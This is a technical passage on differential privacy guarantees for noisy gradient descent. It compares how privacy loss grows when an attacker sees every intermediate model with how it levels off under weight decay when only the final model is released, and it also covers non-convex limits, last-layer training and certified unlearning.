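The standard guarantee assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), analysts who use private stochastic gradient descent normally release only the final model. Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and exchange updates along the way, is an exception. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) calls the setting where the attacker sees only the final model the "hidden state" setting.

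If the loss is convex and smooth, hiding the earlier models improves the guarantee, and weight decay makes the improvement much larger. Consider again the loss zw, with records of 1 and −1 and no limit on w. Suppose every step uses all n records and adds noise of standard deviation σ to the average gradient m. The update is

w ← cw − η(m + noise), with c = 1 − ηλ.

Replacing one record changes m by at most 2/n. After t steps, this has shifted the expected value of w by at most

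(2η/n)(1 + c + … + c^(t−1)) = (2η/n)(1 − c^t)/(1 − c).

The accumulated noise has variance η²σ²(1 − c^(2t))/(1 − c²). Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives

μ = (2/(nσ)) √[ (1 − c^t)/(1 + c^t) · (1 + c)/(1 − c) ].

An attacker who sees the final w can distinguish the two datasets only as well as they could distinguish two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means are μ apart. Weight decay multiplies the effect of a step taken k steps before the end by c^k, where c < 1, while each new step adds fresh noise. The privacy loss therefore levels off as training continues.

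Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024) proved in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* that no other convex, smooth loss with the same limit on gradients does worse, if the step size is not too large. For a ρ-Lipschitz loss, the formula has 2ρ in place of 2. If the attacker sees every model, μ is (2ρ/(nσ))√t, which grows without limit as t increases. The table compares the two values of μ for n = 10,000, ρ = 1, σ = 0.02, η = 0.5 and λ = 0.01.

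| Steps | μ if the attacker sees every model | μ if the attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.20 |

At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 0.2 corresponds to ε of about 0.7, and μ = 1 to about 4.4.

The limiting value is roughly (2ρ/(nσ))√(2/(ηλ)), so halving λ raises it by about 40 per cent. Altschuler and Talwar (2022) showed in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the privacy loss can level off even with λ = 0 if the algorithm keeps the weights inside a bounded region. For a region of diameter 2, however, Bok and colleagues' bound for this case levels off at 2.8 in the example, 14 times as high as with weight decay.

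Altschuler and Talwar's analysis also covers random batches. With strong convexity, the privacy loss stops growing after on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps (200 in the example), ignoring logarithmic factors. Jiayuan Ye and Reza Shokri reached a similar conclusion for batches in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022), also assuming a strongly convex and smooth loss.

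The privacy proof now requires weight decay, although the same training code may be used where weight decay is only a heuristic. The analyst has to fix λ before looking at the data and cannot publish intermediate models. Clipping can invalidate the proof because clipped gradients are not always the gradients of a convex loss, but Altschuler and Talwar point out that they are for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression.

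Bok and colleagues tested their bounds on regularised logistic regression for handwritten digits, at δ = 10⁻⁵. The algorithm went through the batches in a fixed order.

| Passes over the data | ε if the attacker sees every model | ε if the attacker sees only the final model | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.5 | 4.3 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 49.9 | 5.6 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 83.8 | 7.6 | 91.4% |

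The new bound gives a weak guarantee where the previous one was meaningless. The bound was still rising after 200 passes, and increasing training from 50 to 200 passes raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points.

### Why this fails for non-convex losses

A step of gradient descent on a non-convex loss can move two nearby models further apart. If the loss curves downwards with strength up to M, a step with weight decay can multiply the distance between them by 1 + η(M − λ). With M = 10, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the distance can grow by a factor of about 1.1 per step, or more than 10,000 after 100 steps. Weight decay guarantees contraction only if λ exceeds M, and in the two-weight network the data no longer have any effect at that point.

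Annamalai constructed a loss for a one-weight model where hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy. One dataset contains only zeros, and its neighbour also contains a single 1. After each step, the weight carries some evidence about whether the 1 was present. The gradient of the loss measures that evidence, adds it to a running total in the higher digits of the weight and erases the raw value. Each record contributes only a tiny part of this gradient, so clipping barely changes it.

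The final weight then contains the same total that an ideal attacker would calculate after seeing every model. In 10,000 training runs split between the two datasets, the measured privacy loss matched the standard bound at every level tested, from ε = 1 to ε = 10.

Weight decay would not rule out this kind of loss, because the designer of the loss knows λ and can add a small term to each record's gradient that cancels the shrinkage.

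Nobody would train a useful model with Annamalai's loss, and the paper leaves open whether ordinary networks leak as much. Earlier tests on ordinary losses mostly found that the final model leaked less than the standard bound allows. The bound may be too pessimistic for these losses, or the attacks may have been too weak.

The privacy loss can still level off without convexity if something keeps the weights bounded. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, proved this for an algorithm that moves the weights back into a bounded region after every step. The privacy loss takes longer to level off than in the convex case and levels off at a higher value.

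Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, had proved a similar result for clipped gradients and also cover a regularised version without the bounded region. Their numerical illustration uses a region of diameter 3, gradient steps of length at most 0.02, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 per step, which is so much noise that the algorithm would learn very little.

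Weight decay can also bound the distance between two training runs. If both runs clip gradients to norm C and add the same noise, a step changes their distance r to at most (1 − ηλ)r + 2ηC, so the distance never exceeds 2C/λ, whatever the loss. Unlike the convex sensitivity bound 2ρ/(λn), this bound does not shrink as the number of records n grows. With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, it is 200.

### Training only the last layer

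The convex theory applies again if an analyst keeps most of the network fixed and trains only the last layer, for example as a logistic regression with a quadratic term. The fixed part, called the encoder, turns each record into a list of features for the last layer, like the embeddings in Margaryan and Gupta's reconstruction experiments. The loss is convex in the last layer's weights, however complicated the encoder is.

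All the earlier guarantees then apply if the features have bounded length, which the analyst can ensure by rescaling each record's features separately. With 50,000 records, λ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the sensitivity is 0.004. Output perturbation with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02 per weight gives ε = 1 with δ below 2 × 10⁻⁸. For a record whose features have length 1, the noise typically changes the score by 0.02, regardless of the number of features. If the analyst trained the whole network and used the non-convex bound of 2C/λ with C = 1, the same method would need a standard deviation of 1,000.

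The encoder must not come from the private records. Suppose it computes a single feature by projecting each record onto the direction in which the private records vary most. The sign of this direction is arbitrary, so replacing one record can make the software return the opposite direction. Every feature then changes sign, and the trained weight changes from w to −w, a difference of 2|w| however many records there are. The sensitivity proof fails because replacing one record has changed all n losses instead of one.

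An analyst who wants to adapt the encoder to the private data can first train it with private stochastic gradient descent. The privacy loss from this step then adds to that of the last layer.

Margaryan and Gupta note that the same rule applies to other quantities that determine the noise, such as the largest feature length. These must be public, or the analyst must estimate them privately.

Even with a convex last layer, the noise needed for full differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. Across seven datasets at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Margaryan and Gupta's weaker guarantee, which hides only the replacement of a record with a nearby one, gave accuracy 0.6 to 36.5 percentage points higher than full differential privacy did.

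The contraction from weight decay also helps to delete a record from a trained last layer. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, study ridge regression on image features that the DINOv2 network extracts from a dataset of indoor scenes with depth measurements. To delete a record, the algorithm runs a few more gradient steps on the remaining records and adds noise at each step. The steps shrink the deleted record's influence, and the noise hides what is left.

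Benarroch and colleagues use the method of Bok and colleagues to calculate this influence separately for each record. The noise needed for a deletion varied by a factor of about ten between records. Their certificate covers one specific deletion from one dataset, so it is narrower than differential privacy.
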